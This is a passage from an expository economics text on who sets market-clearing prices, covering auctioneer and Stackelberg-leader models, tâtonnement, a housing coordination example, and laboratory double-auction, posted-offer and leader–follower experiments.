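The indifference also depends on people spending what they earn from sales. *On Stability and Learning of Competitive Equilibrium in Generalized Fisher Market Models* (2025) gives an auctioneer the same payoff in a Fisher market, where buyers spend fixed budgets of money on goods in fixed supply. Suppose there is one unit of one good, and buyers have 10 to spend on it. They demand $10/p$ units, so the market clears at a price of 10, and this is the only equilibrium if everyone chooses at once. The value of excess demand is $p(10/p - 1) = 10 - p$. An auctioneer who moved first would want the lowest possible positive price, at which there would be an enormous shortage. (With a different objective, a price-setter who moves first can have good reason to clear the market.)

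### Who changes the prices

The market participant is imaginary, so the proof does not explain how real prices come about. Arrow (1959), in *Toward a theory of price adjustment*, called this a logical gap in the theory of perfect competition. *The Notion of Equilibrium in Microeconomic Theory* (Levine, 1999) quotes the passage where Arrow points out that if everyone takes prices as given, nobody is left to set them.

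Frank Hahn developed the objection in a 1987 essay that Bonanno quotes. Hahn asks why economists treat the equality of supply and demand as an equilibrium. They usually answer that prices would otherwise change, but price-takers cannot change prices, so economists often assign the job to a fictitious auctioneer. Hahn objects that a theory that explains everything else by people's rational choices should explain price changes the same way.

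Walras' law makes this objection harder to answer. Even if a government hired a real official to set prices and paid them the value of excess demand, an official who understood how people respond to prices would have no reason to clear the market. Arrow and Debreu's market participant has a reason to do so only because it ignores those responses.

Arrow himself suggested that firms are price-takers only when supply equals demand. At any other price, each firm has some power over its own price. Suppose the two firms with a unit cost of 2 face a price of 5. As price-takers, both would want to sell without limit, but buyers want only 9 units. A firm that wants to sell more has to consider how many customers a lower price would bring, as a monopolist does. In a shortage, a seller can charge more without losing all its customers, because its rivals have nothing left to sell them.

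This fills the gap with many small price-setters, but it does not guarantee that their decisions will clear the market. Levine stresses that firms have different and imperfect information, so one may see a surplus where another sees a shortage. Levine concludes that the concept of equilibrium cannot be rescued. That goes further than the argument supports, since uncertainty about how prices move does not make the definition of equilibrium inconsistent. Franklin Fisher also objected that the auctioneer model "describes nobody's actual behaviour in most markets", but he tried to replace it with models in which firms quote their own prices and consumers search for low ones at some cost.

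*Rethinking Arrow–Debreu* (Riane, 2025) removes the auctioneer from the abstract economy. Each trader sets its own prices and proposes quantities to buy from and sell to each of the others. The quantity traded is the smaller of what the seller offers and what the buyer requests. An equilibrium without trade always exists, as it does when traders offer only quantities. In equilibria with trade, each seller sells only one good and charges the highest price the rules allow, like the earlier seller who faced a fixed order and a legal price limit. Both welfare theorems fail in this model.

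Price-setting traders do reach the market-clearing outcome under other trading rules. In a 1982 model by Pradeep Dubey, which Riane discusses, traders submit orders that name both a price and a quantity, and each good has a central market that clears at a single price. Under suitable conditions, the Nash equilibria are the market-clearing ones, even with only a few traders. Riane attributes the result to the common clearing price. Dubey's traders name prices themselves, but the central market's rules still fill part of the auctioneer's role by setting one price for each good.

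Another response is that market-clearing equilibrium is a benchmark, not an account of how prices form. Arrow and Debreu say that they do not study stability, which would require describing how a competitive market moves over time. They prove that an equilibrium exists because a model whose equations have no solution cannot describe reality, and because the welfare theorems are about equilibria, so it matters whether there are any. In a 1973 lecture that Levine quotes, Hahn himself wrote that an equilibrium concept is useful partly because "it seems to make precise the limits of economic analysis".

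The existence of an equilibrium does not depend on the imaginary price-setter either. Debreu describes a later proof that works directly with excess demand as a function of prices. For A and B, excess demand for good 1 is positive at low prices and negative at high ones, and it changes continuously, so it must be zero at some price in between.

The benchmark defence is convincing when economists use the equilibrium to measure efficiency. A's price of 1.745 wastes the equivalent of about 5% of both goods, whether or not anyone could have brought about a price of 1. But the defence gives no reason to predict that A and B would trade at 1. To predict that, economists would need to explain who sets the price and what that person would gain from it.

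## Markets where the leader's best choice clears the market

Some leaders have a reason to clear the market, unlike the imaginary price-setter who earns the value of excess demand and foresees how people will respond. Suppose a public body sets the price in the square-root market to maximize total surplus. It charges the market-clearing price of 1, while the profit-seeking seller charged 2. Both leaders move first, commit to a price and know the buyer's tastes, so their prices differ only because they have different objectives.

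Total surplus makes sense only if buyers value goods in money. Goktas and Greenwald describe a leader who clears the market when buyers don't value goods this way.

### Fixed budgets and fixed supplies

In a Fisher market, buyers have fixed budgets and no use for leftover money. The supply of each good is fixed, usually at one unit.

Now add an imaginary auctioneer who sets a price $p_j$ for each good before the buyers choose. If buyer $i$ has a budget of $b_i$ and gets utility $u_i(x_i)$ from the bundle $x_i$, the game is

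$$\min_{p \ge 0}\;\; \max_{x:\; p\cdot x_i \le b_i} \;\; \sum_j p_j + \sum_i b_i \log u_i(x_i)$$

The auctioneer wants this sum to be small and the buyers want it to be large. Each buyer's part of the sum depends only on that buyer's own bundle, so the buyers can act as a team while each maximizes their own utility. Goktas and Greenwald assume that utility is continuous, concave and homogeneous of degree 1, which means that doubling a bundle doubles its utility. Under these assumptions, every market-clearing equilibrium is a Stackelberg equilibrium of this game.

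Take one good in unit supply and two buyers, with budgets of 1 and 2, whose utility is the quantity they get. They buy $1/p$ and $2/p$ units, so the auctioneer's reduced objective is

$$F(p) = p + \log\frac1p + 2\log\frac2p, \qquad F'(p) = 1 - \frac3p$$

| Price | Quantity demanded | $F(p)$ | Slope of $F$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.39 | −2 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.31 | −0.5 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.09 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.23 | 0.25 |
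| 6 | 0.5 | 2.01 | 0.5 |

The auctioneer chooses a price of 3, at which the buyers want exactly the one unit available. The slope of $F$ is supply minus demand, so it is zero only where the market clears.

The slope has the same form with many goods. Because utility is homogeneous, a buyer who spends 1% more money gets 1% more utility. A small extra amount of money $m$ therefore raises $b_i \log u_i$ by $b_i \cdot m/b_i = m$, whoever the buyer is. Raising the price of good $j$ by a small amount $\delta$ hurts buyer $i$ as much as losing $x_{ij}\delta$ in money, where $x_{ij}$ is how much of the good the buyer takes. It also adds $\delta$ to the sum of prices. So wherever $F$ has a slope,

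$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial p_j} = 1 - \sum_i x_{ij}$$

$F$ is also convex in prices, so any local minimum the auctioneer finds is a global minimum. At the minimum, the slope is zero in the price of every good with a positive price. For a free good, the slope may be positive, in which case some of the good is left over. These are the conditions for market clearing.

Even when the auctioneer sets market-clearing prices, the market clears only if the buyers break ties in the right way. Suppose two buyers with budgets of 1 each regard two goods as perfect substitutes. The market-clearing prices are 1 and 1, but at those prices both buyers might ask for good 1, leaving a shortage of good 1 and a surplus of good 2. This is still a Stackelberg equilibrium, since both buyers have a best bundle and the auctioneer cannot do better. Unlike the toll company's revenue, the auctioneer's payoff does not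 depend on how ties are broken.

The result shows that some leader's objective leads to market clearing, but it doesn't show that real price-setters have such an objective, and it is hard to imagine an official who would. The auctioneer wants the buyers to be badly off and prices to be low, and these two aims balance exactly where supply equals demand. That balance can fail if the utility formula changes, even when the buyers' behavior doesn't. Suppose a single buyer with a budget of 3 has the utility $1 + x$ instead of $x$. The buyer ranks quantities as before and still spends everything, so the market still clears at a price of 3. But $1 + x$ is not homogeneous, and the auctioneer would now minimize $p + 3\log(1 + 3/p)$ by charging 1.85.

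*Zero-Sum Stochastic Stackelberg Games* (Goktas, Zhao and Greenwald, 2022) extends the result to Fisher markets that change randomly over time and where buyers can save. The market-clearing equilibria in which behaviour depends only on the market's current state again correspond to Stackelberg equilibria with a price-setting leader.

### Stepping downhill

An auctioneer who does not know the buyers' tastes can still look for the lowest point of $F$ by moving each price a little in the downhill direction. In the one-good market, with a step size of $\eta$, the rule is

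$$p_{t+1} = p_t - \eta\left(1 - \frac{3}{p_t}\right) = p_t + \eta \cdot (\text{excess demand})$$

This is Walras's tâtonnement. Goktas and Greenwald credit Cheung and co-authors with noticing in 2013 that tâtonnement and the downhill search are the same procedure. With a step size of 2, the price moves from 6 to 5, 4.2, 3.63, 3.28 and 3.11. The rule can overshoot badly. At a price of 0.1, excess demand is 29 units, and the same step size would raise the price to 58.1.

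Goktas and Greenwald shrink the steps over time so that prices do not keep overshooting. If utilities are also differentiable and consumption stays away from zero, the best prices found so far come within $\varepsilon$ of equilibrium after a number of steps at most proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$. Halving $\varepsilon$ quadruples this bound. The guarantee requires $F$ to be convex, and the reduced objectives of sellers and toll companies are often not convex.

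Tâtonnement assumes that buyers find their best bundles immediately after each price change. In *Gradient Descent Ascent in Min-Max Stackelberg Games*, Goktas and Greenwald (2022) drop this assumption. In each round, the auctioneer adjusts prices slightly and each buyer moves a little towards a better bundle. They prove that the prices and bundles from a randomly chosen round are close to equilibrium on average, again after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$.

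Both papers test their methods on 500 random markets for each of three kinds of utility, with five buyers and eight goods in each market. The table compares the results with the proven guarantee that the error after $T$ rounds shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

| Utility | What buyers do | 2021 experiments | 2022 experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cobb–Douglas | Spend a fixed share of their budget on each good | Faster than the benchmark | Faster than the benchmark |
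| Linear | Spend everything on the goods that give the most utility per unit of money | About the same as the benchmark | Faster than the benchmark |
| Leontief | Buy goods in fixed proportions | Slowest of the three, but prices converge | Slower than the benchmark |

Goktas and Greenwald attribute the differences to smoothness. A buyer with linear utility may move their whole budget from one good to another after a tiny price change, which puts kinks in $F$. Leontief utility itself has kinks, so the 2021 proof does not cover it.

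The shape of $F$ may be a further reason. With Cobb–Douglas utility, demand for each good depends only on its own price, so the eight goods behave like eight separate copies of the one-good market. With Leontief utility, $F$ depends on prices only through their sum and the cost of each buyer's fixed basket. With only five baskets and eight goods, $F$ does not curve in some directions, and small steps make slow progress across these flat stretches. Results for Leontief utility might therefore be better in markets with many more buyers than goods.

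### Why the auctioneer has to move first

If the auctioneer took quantities as given, its best price would always be zero, because its objective depends directly on prices only through their sum, which it minimizes. Buyers would then want unlimited amounts, so no equilibrium exists in which everyone chooses at once. By contrast, Arrow and Debreu's market participant clears the market when it takes quantities as given but not when it leads.

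The order of moves would not matter if neither side's options depended on what the other side did. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that the value of such a game is the same whoever goes first, provided the payoff is convex in the minimizer's choice and concave in the maximizer's. In the earlier example from Goktas and Greenwald, one player chooses $x$ to minimize $x^2 + y + 1$ and the other chooses $y$ to maximize it. If each could choose any number from −1 to 1, they would choose $x = 0$ and $y = 1$, and the value would be 2 in either order. The order matters in the example because $x + y$ may not exceed zero.

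| Who leads | $x$ | $y$ | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| The minimizer | 1/2 | −1/2 | 3/4 |
| The maximizer | −1 | 1 | 3 |

Each player does better by leading, because its choice limits the other player's options, just as a price limits what a buyer with a fixed budget can buy.

In the Fisher market, one can remove this dependence by replacing the budget limit with a charge. In their 2022 paper, Goktas and Greenwald calculate that the right charge is 1 for each unit of money spent, whatever the buyers' tastes. For the buyers with budgets of 1 and 2, the sum that the auctioneer minimizes and the buyers maximize becomes

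$$p(1 - x_1 - x_2) + \log x_1 + 2\log x_2 + 3$$

Each buyer may now spend any amount, but still chooses to spend exactly their old budget. The price is 3 and the buyers get 1/3 and 2/3 of a unit, whether the auctioneer leads, the buyers lead or everyone chooses at once. With quantities fixed, the auctioneer's part of this sum is the value of excess supply. Minimizing it maximizes the value of excess demand, as Arrow and Debreu's market participant does.

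### A seller in the auctioneer's place

Suppose a seller who wants money owns the single unit and sets the price for the same two buyers. At prices below 3, the seller sells out and earns $p$. At prices above 3, the buyers spend their combined budget of 3 on less than the whole unit. Revenue is therefore the smaller of $p$ and 3.

| Price | Units sold | Revenue | Profit if each unit sold costs 1 |
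|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 30 | 0.1 | 3 | 2.9 |
| 300 | 0.01 | 3 | 2.99 |

The market-clearing price is one of the seller's best choices, but so is every higher price. Any cost per unit sold, however small, makes selling less more profitable. Profit then keeps rising with the price but never reaches 3, so no price is best. Trader A had the same problem with a Cobb–Douglas buyer, who also spent a fixed amount at every price.

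For a seller who makes goods to order at a cost of $c(x)$, the slope of profit is

$$F'(p) = x^*(p) + \big(p - c'(x^*)\big)\frac{dx^*}{dp}$$

At a market-clearing price, the last unit costs as much as it sells for. The second term in the slope of profit with respect to price is then zero, so the slope equals sales, which are positive. If cost and demand change smoothly, a profit-seeking leader can therefore always gain by charging more than the market-clearing price. The two equilibria can coincide only if this calculation does not apply.

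The leader's best price can clear the market when its stock is fixed. If the seller has already made the goods and cares only about money, selling less saves it nothing. Raising the price above the market-clearing level then pays only if sales fall by a smaller percentage than the price rises. Buyers with fixed budgets are the borderline case, since a 1% higher price reduces their purchases by about 1%. The square-root buyer cuts purchases by about 2%. Suppose the seller in that market already has 1/4 of a unit in stock. At a price of 1 it sells everything and earns 1/4, while at 2 it would sell 1/16 of a unit and earn only 1/8. It therefore chooses 1, the market-clearing price.

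Competition can also make the market-clearing price a best choice for the leader. If price-taking rivals can supply the whole market at the leader's own constant unit cost, the leader sells nothing at any price above that cost, so it gains nothing by charging more than the market-clearing price.

### A leader that decides between two market equilibria

Some markets have more than one market-clearing equilibrium, and a leader may determine which one occurs. Rangan (2026), in *Coordination Failures and Stackelberg Leadership in Housing Development with Network Effects*, studies a neighbourhood that becomes more attractive as more people live there. A large developer first commits to a number of homes, not to a price. Many small developers see this number and decide whether to build on the remaining sites. All homes then sell at the price that balances supply and demand.

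A simplified version has 100 sites, with building costs that rise evenly from 0 for the cheapest site to 100 for the most expensive. If there are $n$ homes, each sells for $40 - n$. Once there are 50 homes, shops and a bus line arrive, and the price becomes $140 - n$. Without a large developer, there are two equilibria. If everyone expects an empty neighbourhood, developers build 20 homes, which sell for 20 each. If everyone expects a busy one, they build 70 homes, which sell for 70 each. In both cases the last home built costs as much as it sells for, so no small developer wants to change its decision. Total surplus is 400 in the first case and 4,900 in the second.

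The table shows what happens if the large developer takes the cheapest sites and the small ones respond. Where it gives two figures, the outcome depends on what the small developers expect one another to do.

| Homes the large developer builds | Total homes | Price | Large developer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 or 70 | 20 or 70 | 200 or 1,200 |
| 30 | 30 or 70 | 10 or 70 | −150 or 1,650 |
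| 50 | 70 | 70 | 2,250 |
| 70 | 70 | 70 | 2,450 |
| 80 | 80 | 60 | 1,600 |

The large developer builds 70 homes. It would do so even if it were sure the others would respond to a smaller project in the most favourable way, so its choice does not depend on guessing their expectations. Rangan proves that this holds for a wide range of demand and cost conditions, and that the large developer always builds at least as much as the better equilibrium provides.

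At 70 homes, the outcome is the better market-clearing equilibrium, with the same homes, costs and price. The only benefit of having a leader is that it rules out the worse equilibrium. The small developers also keep the leader from exploiting its position. If it had the neighbourhood to itself, it would build only 50 homes, sell them for 90 each and earn 3,250. If it built 50 with small developers waiting, they would add 20 more and the price would fall to 70.

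The leader does not always stop at the better equilibrium. In Rangan's model it builds more if, at that point, an extra home would raise the price of all homes by making the neighbourhood more attractive. The last homes then cost more to build than they sell for, so a price-taker would not build them, and the outcome is no longer a market-clearing equilibrium. It is nevertheless more efficient. Developers cannot charge existing residents for the improvements that new homes bring, so even the better equilibrium has too few homes. (In the simplified version, homes beyond the fiftieth bring no further improvements, and 70 is the efficient number.)

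The result requires the large developer to draw on the same sites as everyone else and to be large enough. If it has its own technology with a constant unit cost, Rangan finds that pushing the market to the better equilibrium may or may not be worthwhile for it. Rangan also argues that the developer only needs the capacity to build slightly more than the worse equilibrium quantity, but this contradicts the paper's own list of equilibria. In the example, the developer needs to be able to build 50 homes. If it can build only 30, it may end up selling them for 10 each, because the next site costs 30 and nobody else has a reason to build.

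The evidence that real neighbourhoods have two equilibria is suggestive at best. Rangan points to Chicago, where looser building rules near public transport led to no extra construction in five years, and to Auckland, where a similar reform added about 20,000 homes in five years. The two cities differ in many other ways, and the comparison does not involve a large developer who moved first.

A leader could also use a price to rule out the worse equilibrium. Rangan cites a study of Detroit by Owens and co-authors in which government guarantees to developers eliminate an equilibrium with vacant neighbourhoods. In the simplified version, a city could promise to make up the difference if any home sold for less than 70. Developers would then build 70 homes whatever they expected other developers to do, and the homes would sell for 70, so the city would pay nothing.

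## Laboratory markets with posted prices and with open bidding

The calculations so far assume that buyers, sellers and rival firms all choose what pays them most. An experimenter can test this assumption in a laboratory, because they set what each trade is worth to each person and can therefore work out in advance what would happen in either kind of equilibrium.

### A market with a known clearing price

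*An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior* (Smith, 1962) reported ten markets run with students, mostly undergraduates. In the first, eleven buyers and eleven sellers traded an imaginary good. Each buyer received a card with a value, the most they could pay for a unit, and each seller received a card with a cost, the least they could accept. The values ran from $3.25 down to $0.75 in steps of $0.25, and the costs were the same eleven numbers. Nobody saw anyone else's card. A buyer's profit was their value minus the price they paid, and a seller's was the price minus their cost.

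The clearing price is $2.00, because six buyers have values of at least that much and six sellers have costs of at most that much. At $2.50, eight sellers would compete for four buyers. Nobody has to trade at $2.00, though. All eleven pairs could trade if each seller met the buyer whose value equalled the seller's cost, but then nobody would gain anything. Six trades between the buyers with the highest values and the sellers with the lowest costs would produce a total surplus of $7.50.

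Smith used a trading rule now called the double auction. Any buyer could call out a bid, any seller could call out an offer, and anyone on the other side could accept. A buyer and seller who agreed on a price then dropped out until the end of the trading period, which lasted five to ten minutes. In the next period everyone started again with the same card. There was no auctioneer, and trades were binding even at prices that did not clear the market.

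The table shows five of Smith's tests under this rule. The spread is the root-mean-square distance of prices from the clearing price, as a percentage of that price.

| Test | Clearing price | Average price, first period | Average price, last period | Spread, first period | Spread, last period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: values and costs symmetric | 2.00 | 1.80 | 2.03 | 11.8% | 3.5% |
| 2: many traders near the clearing price | 3.425 | 3.47 | 3.42 | 9.9% | 2.2% |
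| 4A: all sellers have the same cost | 3.10 | 3.53 | 3.32 | 19.1% | 7.6% |
| 5A: graduate students of economic theory | 3.125 | 3.12 | 3.12 | 2.0% | 0.6% |
| 6A: all costs far below the clearing price | 10.75 | 5.29 | 10.90 | 53.8% | 9.4% |

Prices came close to the clearing price within three to five periods in four of these tests. They took longest in test 6A, where every seller had a cost of $4 or less. Early sellers were happy with prices around $5 until they saw others get more.

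Test 4A is the exception. Its sellers, like the earlier firms with a constant unit cost, would have earned nothing at the market-clearing price, and they held out for about 20 cents more. The profits were imaginary, so the students may simply have seen no point in trading without a gain. Smith repeated the design with real money, paying traders their profits plus a small sum for each trade. By the third period, every trade took place at exactly $3.10.

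Changing the cards shows whether prices follow supply and demand or settle at a habitual level. After test 5A, Smith gave the buyers higher values, which raised the clearing price to $3.45. The average price overshot to $3.68 in the next period, then fell to $3.52.

Smith also asked what drives the adjustment. The usual answer, from Walras, is that prices change in proportion to excess demand, but Smith's data fitted a different rule slightly better. Let $R(p)$ be traders' total profit if everyone could trade as much as they liked at price $p$. In test 1, $R$ is $7.50 at a price of $2.00 but $8.50 at $2.50, because it includes profits for all eight willing sellers when only four can sell. Under Smith's rule, prices change in proportion to this unattainable extra profit. For smooth supply and demand, the slope of $R$ is supply minus demand, as it was for the auctioneer's objective in the Fisher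 market, so $R$ is lowest where the market clears. Smith called the conclusion tentative, and ten markets are few to distinguish such similar rules.

### Thousands of classroom markets

Teachers have since made the double auction a standard lesson. Between 2013 and 2017, students in several countries traded in about 9,000 double-auction periods on one online teaching platform. In the most common version, five buyers and five sellers could each trade up to three units, and the market-clearing price was about 112. The first trade in a period averaged 15% above this price, but prices then converged to within about 2% of it. The results varied little between countries.

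Efficiency, the share of the maximum total surplus that traders achieve, averaged 82%. About half of the loss came from worthwhile trades that didn't happen, and the other half from traders with low values or high costs displacing others with more to gain. Most classes played only one or two periods, and few paid students in money. More practised traders do better. In one laboratory double auction with four buyers and four sellers, efficiency was 96% in the seventh to ninth periods.

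Traders need not be clever for this to work. If they bid at random but never accept a loss, each price is roughly an independent draw, so an unusually high price tends to be followed by a fall. If prices have variance $\sigma^2$, successive changes have covariance $-\sigma^2$ and each change has variance $2\sigma^2$, so the correlation between them is $-0.5$. In the classroom data it was $-0.46$. Random bidding cannot explain why prices also improved from one period to the next, so the students were learning something, but the trading rule evidently accounts for much of the result.

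A separate collection of 243 classroom markets did less well. Prices nearly always moved in the right direction when supply or demand changed, but they were close to the clearing price about 70% of the time and matched it only 5%. Prices in double auctions also move away from the clearing price more systematically when experimenters give some traders market power.

### Sellers who can cut their prices and sellers who cannot

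In one of his ten tests, Smith let only the sellers call out prices, to imitate a shop. This favoured the sellers at first, and five eager buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, well above the clearing price of $2.25. The remaining sellers then undercut one another, and the last units sold for $2.00. After seeing this, buyers refused high offers in the later periods, and the average price stayed between $2.12 and $2.20. When Smith let buyers bid again, the average rose to $2.23 and then $2.29. Six later sessions gave a similar result, with prices highest when only buyers could call them out and lowest when only sellers could.

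The posted-offer market imitates real shops, which usually keep their prices for longer than a few seconds. Each seller sets a price at the start of a period and keeps it until the period ends. Buyers take turns in random order, buying what they want from whichever sellers still have stock. Plott and Smith (1978), in *An Experimental Examination of Two Exchange Institutions*, had proposed laboratory markets as a "proving ground" for theories about how such rules affect prices. Ketcham, Smith and Williams (1984), in *A Comparison of Posted-Offer and Double-Auction Pricing Institutions*, ran computerized markets under posted-offer and double-auction rules, with two patterns of values and costs and with new and experienced traders. Prices tended to be higher and efficiency lower when sellers posted their prices. Plott (1986), in *Laboratory Experiments in Economics*, drew the same conclusion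 from the early research as a whole, and noted that governments required rules very similar to posted pricing in several regulated industries.

So two rules under which only sellers name prices push prices in opposite directions. The likely reason is that a posted price commits the seller. Smith's sellers could lower an offer at any moment, so a buyer who waited could expect a better one. A seller who has posted a price cannot lower it until the next period, so the buyer gains nothing by waiting. The posted price also applies to every unit the seller sells, as a leader's price does.

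Test 1's values and costs show how posted prices can reduce surplus. If every seller posts $2.50, only four buyers buy. Even if they buy from the four lowest-cost sellers, total surplus falls from the maximum of $7.50 to $7.00. But buyers have no reason to prefer one seller to another at the same price. If they choose at random among the eight sellers willing to trade at $2.50, total surplus averages $5.00, or 67% of the maximum. In a double auction, a low-cost seller without a customer could cut the price during the period.

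Ketcham and colleagues found that the price difference between the two rules seemed to depend on the pattern of values and costs, so it is not a fixed markup. Posted-offer markets generally approach the clearing price over time.

Posted-price markets are only a partial test of the leader's problem. Sellers commit to prices and buyers respond with quantities, as in the Stackelberg model, but several sellers post at once without seeing one another's prices, so each has rivals as well as followers. A price near the clearing price might therefore reflect strong competition between sellers rather than a failure to exploit their position. In some experiments, a computer plays the buyers and takes every profitable unit. This removes noise, but it builds in the best response that the Stackelberg model assumes, whereas a human buyer can refuse a profitable unit out of annoyance at the price.

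### Followers who punish a quantity leader

Experiments with a single leader usually have two people act as two firms. *Stackelberg beats Cournot* (Huck, Müller and Normann, 1999) compared markets in which both firms choose quantities simultaneously with markets in which one chooses first. Some participants had a new partner each round, while others kept the same one.

Total output was higher when one firm led than when firms chose simultaneously, whether partners changed or stayed fixed, as the theory predicts. With changing partners, firms that chose simultaneously produced the predicted total, but leader and follower together produced more than predicted. With fixed partners, both kinds of market produced less because firms partly colluded, though they colluded less when one of them led.

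Along with the excess, followers failed to best-respond. When a leader produced a large quantity, followers often punished the leader by producing more than the quantity that maximized their own profit. Given this behavior, leaders would have earned much more by producing less than the Stackelberg quantity.

This kind of punishment costs the follower little. In the earlier quantity duopoly, the leader makes 6 units and expects the follower to make 3. If the follower makes $3 + d$ units instead, its profit falls by $d^2$ and the leader's falls by $6d$, so one extra unit costs the follower 1 and the leader 6. The follower's profit is flat near its best response, so a small departure barely reduces it, while the leader earns less on every unit it sells.

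Huck and colleagues attributed the departures to a dislike of earning less than the other player. One simple way to model this is to let the follower maximize its own profit minus a fraction $\gamma$ of any amount by which the leader earns more. When the leader is ahead, the follower's best response becomes

$$q_2 = 6 - \frac{q_1}{2(1+\gamma)}$$

With $\gamma = 0$ this is the usual $(12 - q_1)/2$. A higher $\gamma$ makes the follower give way less.

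| $\gamma$ | Follower's response to 6 units | Leader's profit from 6 units | Leader's best output | Leader's profit at its best output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| 0.1 | 3.27 | 16.4 | 5.5 | 16.5 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 12 | 4 | 16 |

Once $\gamma$ exceeds 1/7, the leader's best output is 4 units, the same as if both firms chose at once. Even a mild dislike of earning less than the leader is therefore enough to remove the advantage of moving first. It can also give the leader's profit a second peak. With $\gamma = 0.1$, profit peaks at 16 when the leader makes 4 units and both firms earn the same, and again at 16.5 when the leader makes 5.5 units.

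However, resentful followers alone do not explain why total output was too high. In this model, a leader who knew $\gamma$ would keep the total at 9 units or reduce it to 8. The total exceeds 9 only if the leader misjudges the follower, for example by making 6 units and getting 4 in response. The experiment therefore seems to contradict both parts of the Stackelberg prediction, that followers maximize profit and that leaders fully foresee what followers will do.

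Followers may punish leaders to teach them a lesson when partners are fixed, but this motive makes less sense when partners change, because the benefit then goes mostly to someone else.

### Offers that people refuse

The same behaviour appears in a simpler game, in which the leader proposes all the terms of the trade. The leader proposes how to split 100 units of money, and the follower accepts or rejects. If the follower rejects, both get nothing. A follower who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so the leader should offer almost nothing, as trader A did when it could set both quantities.

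Students on the teaching platform that hosted the double auctions also played this game thousands of times. They offered about 35 on average, and other students rejected many of the smaller offers. In games played only once, the acceptance rate jumped by about 16 percentage points when the offer reached exactly 50. A leader setting a toll faces a similar jump at the price where a traveller switches to the free road.

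People object to more than inequality. In other experiments, they were less likely to reject a small offer from a computer than from a person who stood to gain. This makes it risky to generalize from experiments in which the leader is a program.

Offers also differed considerably between countries, but double-auction prices did not. Competition probably explains the difference. If a buyer in a double auction resents a seller's profit and refuses to trade, another buyer will take the unit, so the refusal barely affects the seller. A lone follower can always hurt the leader by refusing. Among people who care about fairness, market-clearing predictions may therefore hold in the laboratory when predictions about one leader and one follower do not.

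Real firms differ from individual students, and groups might be more calculating. In *Who acts more like a game theorist*, Müller and Tan (2011) note that groups came closer to the subgame-perfect equilibrium than individuals did in earlier one-shot games where two players moved in turn. Müller and Tan extended the comparison to one-shot and repeated Stackelberg markets.

### Price leaders

When firms compete on price, the follower should have less to resent because it earns more than the leader. Kübler and Müller (2002), in *Simultaneous and sequential price competition in heterogeneous duopoly markets*, tested this with pairs of identical firms selling differentiated goods, again with changing partners. They recorded each follower's whole strategy by asking it to state in advance what it would charge in response to every price the leader might set.

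Leaders and followers were both predicted to charge more than firms that set prices simultaneously. Leaders did, but on average followers did not. Followers earned more than they would have in the simultaneous market, and leaders gained nothing from going first.

In the earlier price duopoly, a small change in the follower's price is enough to produce this result: the follower responds to the leader's 4.29 with the simultaneous-move price of 4 instead of 4.07.

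| | Leader's profit | Follower's profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both choose at once | 32 | 32 |
| Follower responds with 4.07 | 32.14 | 33.15 |
| Follower responds with 4 | 31.84 | 33.14 |

The mistake costs the follower only 0.01 in profit but turns the leader's small gain into a small loss. A follower might make it out of indifference to so small an amount, without any spite. So the experiment supports the prediction that price followers do better than price leaders, but the leader's predicted gain is so small that ordinary imprecision eliminates it.

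A change in the order of moves should have a much larger effect when some customers are loyal to one shop and others compare prices, as in Hal Varian's 1980 model. Heggedal, Helland and Moen (2023), in *Sequential Price Setting*, show that if firms in this model set prices in turn, prices rise to the monopoly level in the only symmetric equilibrium, but an asymmetric equilibrium has lower average prices. Their laboratory data strongly supported the qualitative predictions, although a fair number of participants set low prices, which the researchers found puzzling.

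A leader's profit can have two peaks of nearly the same height at very different prices, so a low price need not cost it much. In a small example, two shops with no costs each have one loyal customer, and a third customer buys from the cheaper shop. Each customer would pay up to 10 for one unit. If the leader charges 10, the follower charges slightly less and takes the third customer, so the leader earns 10. If the leader charges just under 5, the follower would earn less than 10 by undercutting, so it charges its loyal customer 10 instead. The leader then sells two units and earns almost 10.

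In all these experiments, the experimenter decided who would lead. When researchers have let quantity-setting firms choose when to move, they have found little evidence for the leadership that theories of timing predict. A firm that expects its rivals to punish a large early output has less reason to go first.
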